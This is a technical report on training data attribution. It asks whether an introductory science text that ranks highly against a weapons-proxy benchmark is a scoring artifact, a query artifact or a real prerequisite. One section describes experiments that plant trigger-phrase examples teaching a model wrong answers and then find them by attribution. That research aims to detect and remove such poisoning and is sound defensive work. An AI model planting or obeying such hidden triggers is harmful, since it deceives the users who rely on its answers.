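# Why introductory science texts rank highly for hazardous capabilities: attribution artifact or real prerequisite

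## What it means when an ordinary science text ranks highly

Training data attribution traces a machine learning model's behaviour back to the documents it was trained on. An attribution method gives every document in the training corpus an influence score, which estimates how much the document contributed to a given behaviour. Researchers use these scores to debug strange outputs, find mislabelled data and choose what to train on. Some also hope to use them for safety. If a language model can produce information about biological or chemical weapons that its developer doesn't want it to have, attribution might show which documents the information came from, and the developer could leave them out of the training data.

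Suppose a developer scores every document in a corpus against a multiple-choice hazard benchmark and sorts the documents from highest to lowest. Some of the top documents are hazardous text, meaning that they directly state knowledge the developer wants the model to lack. An introductory microbiology chapter also ranks near the top, though it appears to be benign text, meaning that it has no hazardous content of its own. The developer then has to decide whether to remove the chapter.

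The case is invented, but it is close to what developers already do. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source attribution library and includes an example configuration file that scores a public training corpus against the biology questions of a well-known hazard benchmark. Developers have also deleted hazardous text from training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training models from scratch, while trying to keep the models' harmless abilities. They chose the documents with a classifier rather than attribution, but they also had to decide how to separate ordinary science from hazardous material.

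### The leave-one-out question

Behind every influence score stands a question about a training run that never happened: what would the model do if this one document had not been in the training data? Write $f$ for some measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability the model gives to the right answer on a benchmark question. Write $\theta$ for the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) after training on everything, and $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training on everything except document $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is then

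$$f(\theta) - f(\theta_{-z}).$$

If it is positive, the document helped.

Nobody can compute this exactly for every document in a large corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used a web corpus of 365 million passages and documents. Retraining once without each of them would take 365 million more runs, and even one run of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, is expensive. One run per document would also not be enough, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order. This changes the question slightly, from what training on such data does on average to how different data would have changed this particular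 model. Another approach is to train many models on random subsets of the corpus and fit a score for each document to the results, but according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), accurate scores may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

### How influence functions approximate it

Influence functions, an idea from robust statistics, replace the deletion with a nudge. Give document $z$ very slightly more weight in training and ask how fast $f$ changes. That rate is a derivative, and it can come from the finished model with no retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it as

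$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

$L(z,\theta)$ is the loss, the model's prediction error on the document. $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ is the document gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how that error would change if the parameter moved. Training moves parameters against this gradient, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

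$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the document's effect on the parameters in directions where changing them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, and enlarges it where changing them would raise that loss only slightly.

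The query gradient, $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$, lists the parameter changes that would make the right answer more likely. The product is large when training on the document moves the parameters in a direction that helps the model answer the question.

The middle factor, the inverse Hessian, can reverse the ranking of two documents. In a toy example with made-up numbers, a model has two parameters and the query gradient is (1, 1). Document A pushes the first parameter by 2, and document B pushes the second by 0.5. Without the Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 0.5. If the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, A's score becomes 2/4 = 0.5 and B's becomes 0.5/0.5 = 1, so B ranks higher.

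The exact inverse of the Hessian is infeasible to compute for a real model, because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. With 8 billion parameters, it has about $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Every practical method therefore approximates the inverse. A method can save a lot of work by multiplying the query gradient by the approximate inverse once, after which it needs only one gradient and one dot product per document.

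This formula doesn't fully answer the leave-one-out question, for two reasons. Deleting a document reduces its weight to zero, but the formula extrapolates from the slope at full weight, as if the line stayed straight. The derivation also requires training to end at a unique best set of parameters, which doesn't happen with large neural networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore read their scores as estimates of how the parameters would shift if they had to stay close to their final values, and they expect the scores to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. If introductory biology helps a model mainly by building basic concepts early in training, scores computed from the finished model may not reflect that, and a low rank would be weak evidence that the text did nothing.

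The methods that appear later in the report differ mostly in how they handle the Hessian:

- Gradient similarity ignores it and compares the document gradient with the query gradient directly, by dot product or by the angle between them.
- EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, plus a correction to their eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters.
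- TRAK approximates the network by a simpler model for which good attribution formulas exist. It compresses the gradients with random projections and needs only a handful of trained models.
- TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, also compresses gradients. It rescales them with statistics that the optimizer keeps during training, and it sets every gradient to the same length so that documents with unusually large gradients do not dominate.
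- Unrolled differentiation works backwards through the training run itself, step by step. MAGIC does this exactly, so it needs no Hessian approximation, but it does need the intermediate states of the run.
- BM25 is a classical search formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. It never looks at the model, and researchers use it as a baseline for plain word matching.

How well each of these agrees with actual retraining varies a great deal.

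### From a benchmark to a forget set

The developer in the example wants to trace a capability, but the formula takes a number as input. The developer gets that number from a capability query, a set of questions or tasks whose answers stand for the capability. For hazardous biology and chemistry, the usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released it as a public set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions.

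WMDP uses proxy questions because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself help an attacker. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge. They also sort knowledge into levels. General biology, such as the textbook line about mitochondria, belongs to the level they want models to keep. WMDP tests the level above it, and the real hazards lie beyond that. The microbiology chapter is therefore the kind of text they hoped to leave alone. They also warn that a model with a high score may not be dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning ability to combine the facts it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering pretraining data, likewise treats the biology questions as a test of related factual knowledge, not of the capability to do harm, and notes that models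 can score well on them through shortcuts.

Each question has its own query gradient. To get one ranking for the whole benchmark, the developer averages these gradients and scores every document against the average. The formula is linear in the query gradient, so this gives the same result as scoring each document on every question and averaging the scores, as long as the method does not rescale the combined gradient. The Bergson configuration file specifies this kind of averaging over the WMDP biology questions.

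Averaging favours documents that have a small effect on many questions over those that have a large effect on a few. In a hypothetical example, the microbiology chapter adds 0.01 to the score on each of the 1,273 questions, while a specialised hazardous document adds 2 on only three of them. The chapter averages 0.01 and the hazardous document averages 6/1,273, or about 0.005, so the chapter ranks higher. The ranking is calculated correctly, but a developer who reads it as "most dangerous first" has misread it.

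*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tests how much the selection of evaluation questions matters for models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning (a shorter, later round of training) on bad advice. Query gradients from 22, 36 or all 44 questions led to nearly the same relation between a training example's rank and the misbehaviour of models trained on examples of that rank. Using only one of the three groups of questions made filtering slightly better on that group. These results suggest that the exact number of questions matters little, but they are weaker evidence about the questions' content, since all 44 measure one broad tendency, while a biology benchmark can mix specialist knowledge with things any biology student knows.

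To delete anything, the developer must choose a cut-off in the ranking. The documents above it become the forget set, which is deleted before training or unlearned afterwards. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ranked about 25,000 fine-tuning documents for each of several behaviours, removed the top 10% and in a second pass the top 25%, and compared the retrained models with models that had lost equally many random documents. For most of the behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Those behaviours were mostly habits of style and tone, such as bold formatting, so the result need not carry over to factual knowledge. But it does show that every ranking has a top 10%, even when no document in it matters much. In a corpus of 365 million documents, a 10% cut-off would select 36.5 million, and it would be surprising if none were textbooks.

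### Why the chapter might be there

The chapter's high rank could be a scoring artifact: a product of how the method computes the score, with no matching effect on the model. Perhaps the chapter shares a question-and-answer layout with the benchmark, or the Hessian approximation exaggerates its gradient. If the developer ran a retraining test, which means training again without the chosen documents and comparing the new model with the original, the model would do just as well on the benchmark. (The same null result could arise because other documents supply the same knowledge, so the test needs some care.)

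The chapter's high rank could also be a query artifact. In that case the chapter really does raise the benchmark score, but it does so by teaching the general science that the capability query tests alongside the hazardous skill. A better attribution method would not fix this. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) states that influence is only defined relative to a behaviour measure, an intervention and a training process, and that changing any of these can reorder the documents even when every score is exact. Only a disagreement under one fixed specification counts as approximation error. That includes scoring artifacts but not query artifacts, where the scores correctly measure influence on the wrong behaviour.

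The chapter may also be a prerequisite, meaning that the model would learn or perform the hazardous skill less well without what it teaches. People can't follow a specialist paper without the vocabulary, but whether language models have similar prerequisites, and for which skills, is an empirical question. Chang and colleagues found that many passages with high influence on a factual answer do not state the fact. These passages instead strengthen the model's expectations about common names, entities and types of relation. So a high rank for a text without hazardous content is not in itself a sign that the method has failed. It doesn't favour the prerequisite explanation much either, because general knowledge of this kind would also help with the easy questions on a benchmark.

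These explanations can be true at the same time, each accounting for part of the score, and examining the ranking more closely will not separate them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text's structure, source and overlap in wording can all drive the same score. It treats a plausible explanation for a high ranking as only a hypothesis.

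The developer should first read the document to rule out a hazardous passage in otherwise benign text, such as a boxed case study or text from another page that a web scraper joined to the chapter. Scores for single tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) can show the reader where to look. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes from earlier attribution work that tokens in pretraining data can differ in their influence on what a model can do. Grosse and colleagues use such scores to find cases where one phrase or sentence accounts for a document's influence. But a high-scoring phrase may be harmless. Matlin and colleagues describe research on toxic language in which isolated outlier tokens in benign text were one of the things that raised document scores. If the highest-scoring text in the microbiology chapter is a table heading, the developer should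 suspect the scoring method again.

### What hangs on the answer

Deleting the chapter always removes whatever ordinary biology the model would have learned only there. The benefit depends on why the chapter ranked highly. Deletion might achieve nothing, or it might actually remove the dangerous skill. It might also lower the benchmark score while leaving the skill intact, which is arguably worse than achieving nothing if the developer then relaxes other safeguards.

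*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the effect of having trained on particular examples ("untraining") from removing the whole body of knowledge those examples represent ("unlearning"). A developer who worries about weapons wants the knowledge gone, but an attribution ranking lists particular examples, and the microbiology in one chapter also appears in many other places. Matlin and colleagues add that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing part of the data mixture are different changes to training, so an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about the others. An influence score estimates the effect of slightly reweighting one document, while the developer is considering deleting a whole forget set at once.

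## How the scoring method can lift an irrelevant text

An influence score is essentially a dot product of two very long lists of numbers, and a document can score highly even if it has little to do with the query. If that explains the microbiology chapter's rank, the rank is a scoring artifact. The cause may be the size of the document's gradient, the way the method combines the document's tokens, the approximations that make the calculation feasible, or chance differences between training runs. A developer can look for signs of most of these without retraining a large model.

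### Large gradients

Write $g_q$ for the query gradient and $g_z$ for the document gradient, with signs chosen so that a positive score means the document helped. Their dot product splits into three factors:

$$\text{score}(z) = \|g_q\| \; \|g_z\| \; \cos\alpha.$$

Here $\|g_q\|$ and $\|g_z\|$ are the lengths of the two gradients, and $\alpha$ is the angle between them. The same split holds for a method that uses the Hessian if it first applies half of the correction to each gradient. Since $\|g_q\|$ is the same for every document, the ranking depends only on $\|g_z\|$ and $\cos\alpha$.

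Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query gradient has norm 1. A textbook chapter whose gradient has a norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.02 with the query scores 1.0. A page directly about the subject, with a norm of 4 and a cosine of 0.2, scores 0.8. The chapter ranks first even though its gradient is almost at right angles to the query. Dividing each score by the document's gradient norm reverses the order, giving the page 0.2 and the chapter 0.02.

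When the scoring method lifts an irrelevant text, that text ranks highly for unrelated queries. TrackStar gives all gradients the same length because of this problem, and Chang and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that had already described it.

A document with a large gradient does move the parameters further, though, so the chapter's unnormalised score of 1.0 may be an accurate estimate. Dividing by the norm instead ranks documents by how much they would help the query for a given change in the model's overall loss. However, the unnormalised score is more sensitive to errors in the cosine, because it multiplies them by the norm. An error of 0.01 shifts the chapter's score by 0.5 and the page's by only 0.04.

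Document length affects the gradient norm, and the direction depends on whether the method sums or averages over tokens. If a document has $T$ tokens whose gradients are about equally large and point in unrelated directions, their sum grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ and their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A 10,000-token chapter would then have a gradient ten times larger than that of a 100-token note under summing, and ten times smaller under averaging. TrackStar sums, and Chang and colleagues report larger gradients for longer passages. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) averaged over tokens in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* and found the largest norms among the shortest responses. A long chapter usually enters the corpus as several pieces, which limits the effect in both directions.

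Normalising removes the gradient's norm from the score, but the text's length still affects it. Suppose a chapter contains a sentence whose gradient has norm 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with the query, along with 99 sentences whose gradients are just as large but point in directions unrelated to the query and to each other. The chapter's combined gradient still has a dot product of 0.2 with the query, but its norm is about 10, so its cosine is only 0.02. The sentence would score ten times higher on its own than the chapter does. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that normalisation favoured short sentences.

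Normalising gradients can improve or worsen the results, depending on the task. In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 4,750 ordinary examples and 250 harmful ones. They then looked for the examples behind a harmful response using TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several points in training. Only 3.5% of its top ten results were harmful examples, less than random picking would give. Applying layer normalisation to the gradients raised this to 63.5%. In another task, 100 of 1,000 training examples gave the chemical symbol of silver as that of sodium, and normalising lowered the share of these examples in TracIn's top 25 from 64.7% to 45.8%.

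The developer can check this with little extra work, because computing a score already produces most of the necessary figures. They can list the gradient norm, length and cosine for the top few hundred documents alongside those for a random sample. If the chapter has an unusually large norm and an ordinary cosine, it ranked highly because of the size of its gradient.

### Evidence diluted across tokens

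A standard document score includes every token in the document, though most have nothing to do with any particular question. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects rankings. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) consists of invented facts, so they know which documents taught the model each one.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of fact. In the first, a made-up function returns the same made-up token whatever its input. In the second, a rule sends items such as suitcases to the Cedar queue or the Birch queue depending on one property, such as a red strap, while three other properties make no difference. The test questions use inputs and wording that appear in none of the documents stating these facts. In the main experiments, they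 used 50 facts, varied the number of supporting documents per fact from 1 to 50, and trained three models for each setting. For a fact with $N$ supporting documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top $N$.

On the function task, TRAK found 88% of the supporting documents when each fact had one and 7% when each had 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. With 50 documents per fact, 46 or 47 of the top 50 documents in an average TRAK ranking were about other functions. BM25 found all the supporting documents by matching words, since each function has a unique name.

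Dilution across tokens is only one cause of this decline. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers per gradient in TRAK instead of the usual 4,000, it still found 51% at 50 documents per fact. They also held the number of training steps roughly constant, so the models saw each document 200 times when it was the only one for its fact and 4 times when there were 50. Deleting one of 50 documents that teach the same thing would also hardly change the model, which is a problem for retraining tests too. A low score for each document is then correct, but documents about other functions should score even lower.

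Imitating the format of the questions did more damage than repetition. For every real document, Yu and colleagues added a decoy: one line that copies the wording of the test question and ends in the same answer, but names a different function. TRAK's share fell to about zero and EK-FAC's to 6% on average. No standard gradient score ranked a supporting document above a decoy for the same question more than half the time. One reason is that the decoys were much shorter, with about 12 tokens compared with about 250 in the real documents. When the researchers summed token scores instead of averaging them, EK-FAC recovered to 44%. However, the decoys were designed to be irrelevant, and no retraining test showed that they were. Since they contain the right answer, they may have pushed the model towards it a little.

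A textbook chapter that ends in four-choice review questions shares its format with a multiple-choice hazard benchmark. Chang and colleagues saw a related effect. Even with a Hessian approximation, many of their top results mainly matched the template of the queries. They reduced this by estimating part of the approximation from the test questions, which shrinks the gradient directions that all the questions share. A developer can test whether format is raising a chapter's score by scoring it again without the review questions. If the score falls sharply, the format was probably responsible.

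### Confident predictions and the factor (1 − p)

Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $M = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Both depend on the parameters only through $p$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla M = -\left(\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right)\nabla p = -\frac{1}{p\,(1-p)}\,\nabla p,$$

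and therefore

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla M.$$

The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient, but it shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. It is half the size of the log-odds gradient for a token at probability 0.5 and a hundredth of the size at 0.99. The log-odds gradient with respect to the raw output scores, which the model turns into probabilities, always has a norm between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, however confident the prediction.

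This hurts attribution because the model confidently predicts the tokens that state a well-learned fact. In one document about a routing rule, cross-entropy gradients gave the highest scores to item names, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the words that state the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

As a second change, Yu and colleagues averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. For one model trained with decoys, the plain gradient dot product found 1% of the supporting documents. Keeping only the top tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across all settings, the combination improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. The routing rules remained hard even for EK-FAC, the best gradient method there, which rose from 19% to 55%.

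CATT is a narrow test in which every answer is a single token, and the fine-tuning lowered the scores of the three models that Yu and colleagues checked by 16 to 30 points on a general knowledge test. The top-token rule may also bring back a length effect, which CATT could hardly reveal because its fact documents are all of similar length. The ten largest of 2,000 noisy token scores will tend to be higher than the ten largest of 200, so the rule would favour a long chapter.

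The change of loss also helped in a retraining experiment on real facts. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on about 1.56 million examples made from encyclopedia sentences. For 50 facts, they removed the 11,522 examples that a method ranked highest and retrained with eight random seeds. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 8 points for TRAK and 30 for EK-FAC with the standard scores, and by 40 and 44 points with log-odds. Keeping only the top tokens made little further difference.

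In the same experiment, removing every example labelled as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. That fits the finding by Chang and colleagues that many influential passages do not state the fact. Some of the influential examples here taught the form of answer that a type of question needs. Removing the examples selected by log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, by 8 to 15 points.

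The factor $(1-p)$ could cause a method that uses cross-entropy to rank an introductory textbook too low, even if the hazardous skill depends on what the book teaches. This is an inference that Yu and colleagues did not test. A model trained on thousands of texts that cover the basics of cell biology should assign high probability to much of an introductory chapter, so the chapter's gradient would be small. In CATT, the factor averaged below 0.01 for memorised documents and about 0.17 to 0.20 for the decoys, roughly a twentyfold difference. The effect on a real textbook should be milder, since ordinary prose stays partly unpredictable even on a familiar subject.

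If the inference holds, this part of the method lowers the score of a prerequisite the model has already mastered, so a chapter that still ranks highly needs another explanation. Its score may come from passages the model predicts badly, such as a garbled table or a reference list. Token-level scores would show whether it does. If so, rescoring the chapter with log-odds should move it down relative to texts the model has learned well.

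The same factor affects the query when the developer measures benchmark performance by the log-probability of the right answer. Other things equal, a question the model answers correctly with probability 0.25 contributes 75 times as much gradient as one it answers correctly with probability 0.99. The averaged query therefore mostly represents questions the model still gets wrong.

### Approximate curvature and compressed gradients

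Researchers can measure an attribution method's total error on a model small enough to retrain hundreds of times. They retrain it on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the method's scores for the included documents to predict how well the new model will do on a test item. The correlation between predicted and actual results shows how far to trust the scores.

Quirke and colleagues did this with 400 retrained models and 50 test items. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They included SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each.

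| Method | What it works from | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few segments of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | the finished model, full gradients | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | the finished model, compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC scored nearly perfectly on this test, so the other methods' weakness comes mainly from their approximations. By Pearson correlation, EK-FAC accounts for about 9% of the variation between retrained models and TrackStar for about 4%. Nobody can repeat this test on a frontier model, where the figures could be better or worse. The test also scores sums over large random sets of documents, so it provides little direct evidence about whether the top twenty documents in a ranking are right.

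Underestimating the curvature can greatly raise a document's score. In the earlier toy example, document B scored 0.5/0.5 = 1 because the loss had a curvature of 0.5 in B's direction. If the approximation put that curvature at 0.05, B would score 10. To prevent such jumps, many methods add a small constant, called damping, to all the curvatures. But too much damping removes the curvature correction.

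Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this point mathematically in an early critique, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* When the Hessian has low rank, as they expect in models fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters, the damped inverse is close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix, so the method does little more than compare gradients. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with benign ones and looked for the examples behind a harmful response. When half the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92.5% of the time. When 8% was harmful, the best of them did so 7.3% of the time, no better than chance. For a request about insider trading, one method's top result was advice on recycling paper, and the top result from the other two was an explanation of linear regression.

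They also suggested that the failures might arise because fine-tuning does not end at a clear optimum and because changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. As evidence for the second reason, they found that harmful and benign fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, though only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the parameter change, which weakens this evidence. They favoured comparing the model's internal representations of two texts instead, but that method has also done badly since. In CATT, it found 10% of the supporting documents on the function task, and none when decoys were present.

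Compression adds random error. If a random projection reduces each gradient to $k$ numbers, the typical error in a cosine is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. TRAK usually keeps 4,000 numbers, which gives a typical error of 0.016, nearly as large as the textbook chapter's cosine of 0.02. The largest of 365 million such errors would be nearly six times the typical one, so an unrelated document could reach a cosine of about 0.09 by chance. TrackStar keeps 65,536 numbers, which would lower that maximum to about 0.02. These are rough estimates that treat the errors as independent and leave out the Hessian correction.

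Corpus size also matters for other kinds of error. Chang and colleagues scored TRAK by averaging 1/rank for the first sentence that states the fact in question. It scored 0.401 when each query had 300 distractors and 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences. They put this down largely to TRAK's choice of loss and its lack of normalisation. A method that looks adequate in a small trial can therefore fill the top of a large ranking with irrelevant text.

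To check for compression errors, a developer can rescore the top few thousand documents with a new random projection or with uncompressed gradients. Documents that ranked highly only because of these errors will drop.

### Differences between training runs

Even an exact score may describe only one model. For their retraining experiment, Yu and colleagues chose 50 facts that their first model answered correctly. Models trained on the same data with new seeds answered 86% of them correctly on average, with a range of 80% to 92%. Changing the seed alone therefore made about one answer in seven wrong.

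Rankings can also vary between training runs. In one CATT setting with decoys, a method that compares gradients by cosine similarity found an average of 26% of the supporting documents across three models that differed only in the order of their training data, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Many other settings were much more stable. A ranking averaged over 1,273 benchmark questions should also be steadier than one for a single fact, because the answers that change differ from run to run.

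If a chapter ranks near the top for one model and far down for a second model trained on the same data, its high rank is probably an effect of the particular training run. Quirke and colleagues note that averaging the results of several runs can make scores more accurate, though they give no figures. To avoid repeating pretraining, a developer can repeat a fine-tuning stage or train two small models on the same data with different seeds.

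### A checklist for a suspicious rank

Four comparisons cover most of these problems:

- Score the chapter against questions on unrelated subjects, such as history or law, in the same four-choice format. If it ranks about as highly there, suspect its gradient size or its format.
- Compare normalised and unnormalised scores. A text that ranks highly only without normalisation probably has a large gradient, and one that ranks highly only with it may just be short.
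- Use a second method whose approximations differ from the first. Two methods that both use cross-entropy on the finished model can make the same mistake, so a change of loss, or MAGIC on a smaller model, is more informative.
- Repeat the scoring on a model trained with a second seed.

The developer should run the same comparisons on a few hundred random documents, since a chapter's rank may be stable only because every document's rank is stable.

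If the chapter passes, something in its content probably does bear on the benchmark questions, so a retraining test is worth running. The benchmark score might still not fall without the chapter, because most attribution methods assume that effects add up and that small changes predict large ones, so their results can agree and still be wrong. Passing also does not show whether the chapter is a prerequisite or a query artifact. If the chapter fails, its ranking is no longer a reason to suspect it, but it may still be relevant, since a prerequisite that the model has mastered may have a small gradient and an unstable rank.

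## How the choice of test questions can lift a general science text

A microbiology chapter that passes all four of those comparisons may still rank highly because of a query artifact. To answer a benchmark question about a pathogen, a model needs vocabulary, general biology and some skill at multiple-choice tests, as well as the specialist knowledge the question is meant to test. The chapter can supply everything except the specialist knowledge. If removing the chapter lowers the model's score by 3 points, and a first-year student could answer every question the model now gets wrong, then the influence score was accurate, but the developer has learned very little about weapons.

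Because the chapter's score is an average over questions, the developer can check for this pattern by scoring the chapter on each question separately and asking a biologist to mark the questions that need specialist knowledge. If nearly all of the chapter's influence falls on the unmarked questions, a query artifact is likely.

A query that mixes general and specific abilities can also make deletion harm a model's general performance. In the research on toxic language that Matlin and colleagues describe, dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence cut a small model's toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of them cut it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. These results were partly due to function words, such as "the" and "of", which had raised the documents' scores along with the toxic passages.

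### Exact rankings that disagree

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* also writes its definition of influence as a formula. Let $B$ be the behaviour measure and $q$ the query. The developer changes the training data in some way that involves document $z$, for example by removing it, and then applies a training process, which produces new parameters $\theta_z$. The influence of $z$ is

$$I(q,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_z) - B(q;\theta)\right],$$

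where the average covers random variation in training. If the change is removal, a negative value means that the document helped.

To find out how much the choice of measure, data change and training process matters, the researchers used a model simple enough for near-exact answers, logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where training has a single best solution. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they ranked 1,000 training examples. They compared the rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair alike and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

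| What differs | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour measure | loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour measure | loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Change to the data | removal and a tiny extra weight | 0.980 | 94% |
| Change to the data | removal and a large extra weight | 0.771 | 59% |
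| Training process | one gradient step and five | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training process | one gradient step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 38% |

The logit is the raw output score for the right class, and the hard margin is that score minus the highest score of any wrong class. Loss and logit both measure success, but they ordered about 30% of the pairs differently. Swapping loss for logit changed most of the ranking but left 79% of the top 5% in place. This overlap matters more than $\tau$ to a developer who deletes only the top of the list, and the two don't always move together.

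The soft margin gave the same ranking as the loss because, for a single question, it always rises when the loss falls. The rankings are no longer guaranteed to match when averaging over 1,273 benchmark questions, because switching from log-probability to log-odds also changes how much each question counts.

### Which part of the answer to measure

The same study then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 school science questions with explanations and answers. The researchers gave 500 of the examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. They then tried to find both kinds of damage with four attribution methods, each paired with four behaviour measures. The measures were response loss, which averages over all tokens of the response; explanation loss, which covers only the explanation; answer logit, which is the raw score of the answer letter;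 and answer margin, which is that score minus the score of the strongest competing letter.

Each ranking's score is the area under its precision–recall curve, which is about 0.1 for a random order here and 1 for a perfect one. In the search for wrong answers, answer logit and answer margin scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while explanation loss scored between 0.11 and 0.13. The order reversed in the search for swapped explanations, where plain gradient similarity scored 0.596 with explanation loss and 0.242 with answer margin.

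Another experiment more closely resembles the case of the microbiology chapter. The researchers planted 500 harmful examples that taught the model to answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. They also added 500 decoys, which used the same phrase in a different context and kept the right answer. Like benign text, the decoys shared the vocabulary of the harmful examples without teaching the harmful behaviour. When the researchers ranked texts by comparing the model's internal representations of them, decoys made up 21% of the 500 highest-ranked texts, twice their share in a random selection.

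TracIn did much better, but only with some measures. It scored 0.872 with answer logit, 0.782 with answer margin, 0.481 with response loss and 0.104 with explanation loss. With answer logit, decoys made up 0.1% of its top 500.

The researchers also checked these rankings by retraining. The original model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of the prompts meant to trigger it. They removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest and trained again:

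| Examples removed | Harmful share of the removed set | Planted answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Top 500 by answer logit | 84% | 5.3% |
| Top 500 by answer margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| Top 500 by response loss | 50% | 56.3% |
| 500 at random | 11% | 80.9% |
| All 500 harmful examples | 100% | 5.0% |

Accuracy on clean questions barely changed. The figure for response loss had a standard deviation of 35 points across runs. The answer-based measures had therefore identified real causes, and removing three-quarters of the harmful examples worked as well as removing them all.

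Tracing the wrong behaviour spoiled the result even when the prompts were right. When the researchers kept the triggering prompts but traced the correct answer instead of the planted one, the score for TracIn with answer logit fell from 0.872 to 0.061. None of the four measures compensated for this mismatch.

Using the answer logit does not always help, though. TracIn reached only 0.464 with the answer logit on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the planted behaviour less well. On Qwen3-8B, the three other gradient methods stayed below 0.23 with every measure. In a separate test on mislabelled photographs, switching from loss to logit improved TracIn's results but worsened those of a method that uses the Hessian.

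On a multiple-choice hazard benchmark, the answer margin doesn't change when a text only teaches the model to reply with a letter. Suppose the model gives the right letter a probability of 20%, each wrong letter 10%, and all other continuations 50%. After training on a chapter with review questions, it replies with a letter more often, and the figures become 36%, 18%, and 10%. The log-probability of the right letter has risen by 0.59, so the chapter gets credit under that measure. The margin is the same as before, because the right letter is still twice as likely as each wrong one. General biology can still raise the margin, however, because it helps the model tell right options from wrong ones.

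### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer altogether. They argue that scores for one test response favour training texts that share its wording, even when the developer cares about something more abstract. Inside a language model, each layer turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers, its activations $a_\ell(x;\theta)$. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction $v$ among these numbers, which researchers can find with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The strength of the concept is then

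$$f_v(x;\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta).$$

Concept Influence replaces $f$ with $f_v$ in the influence formula and changes nothing else. A document ranks highly if training on it makes the model represent the test response as a stronger example of the concept. The test responses still affect the ranking because the activations depend on them.

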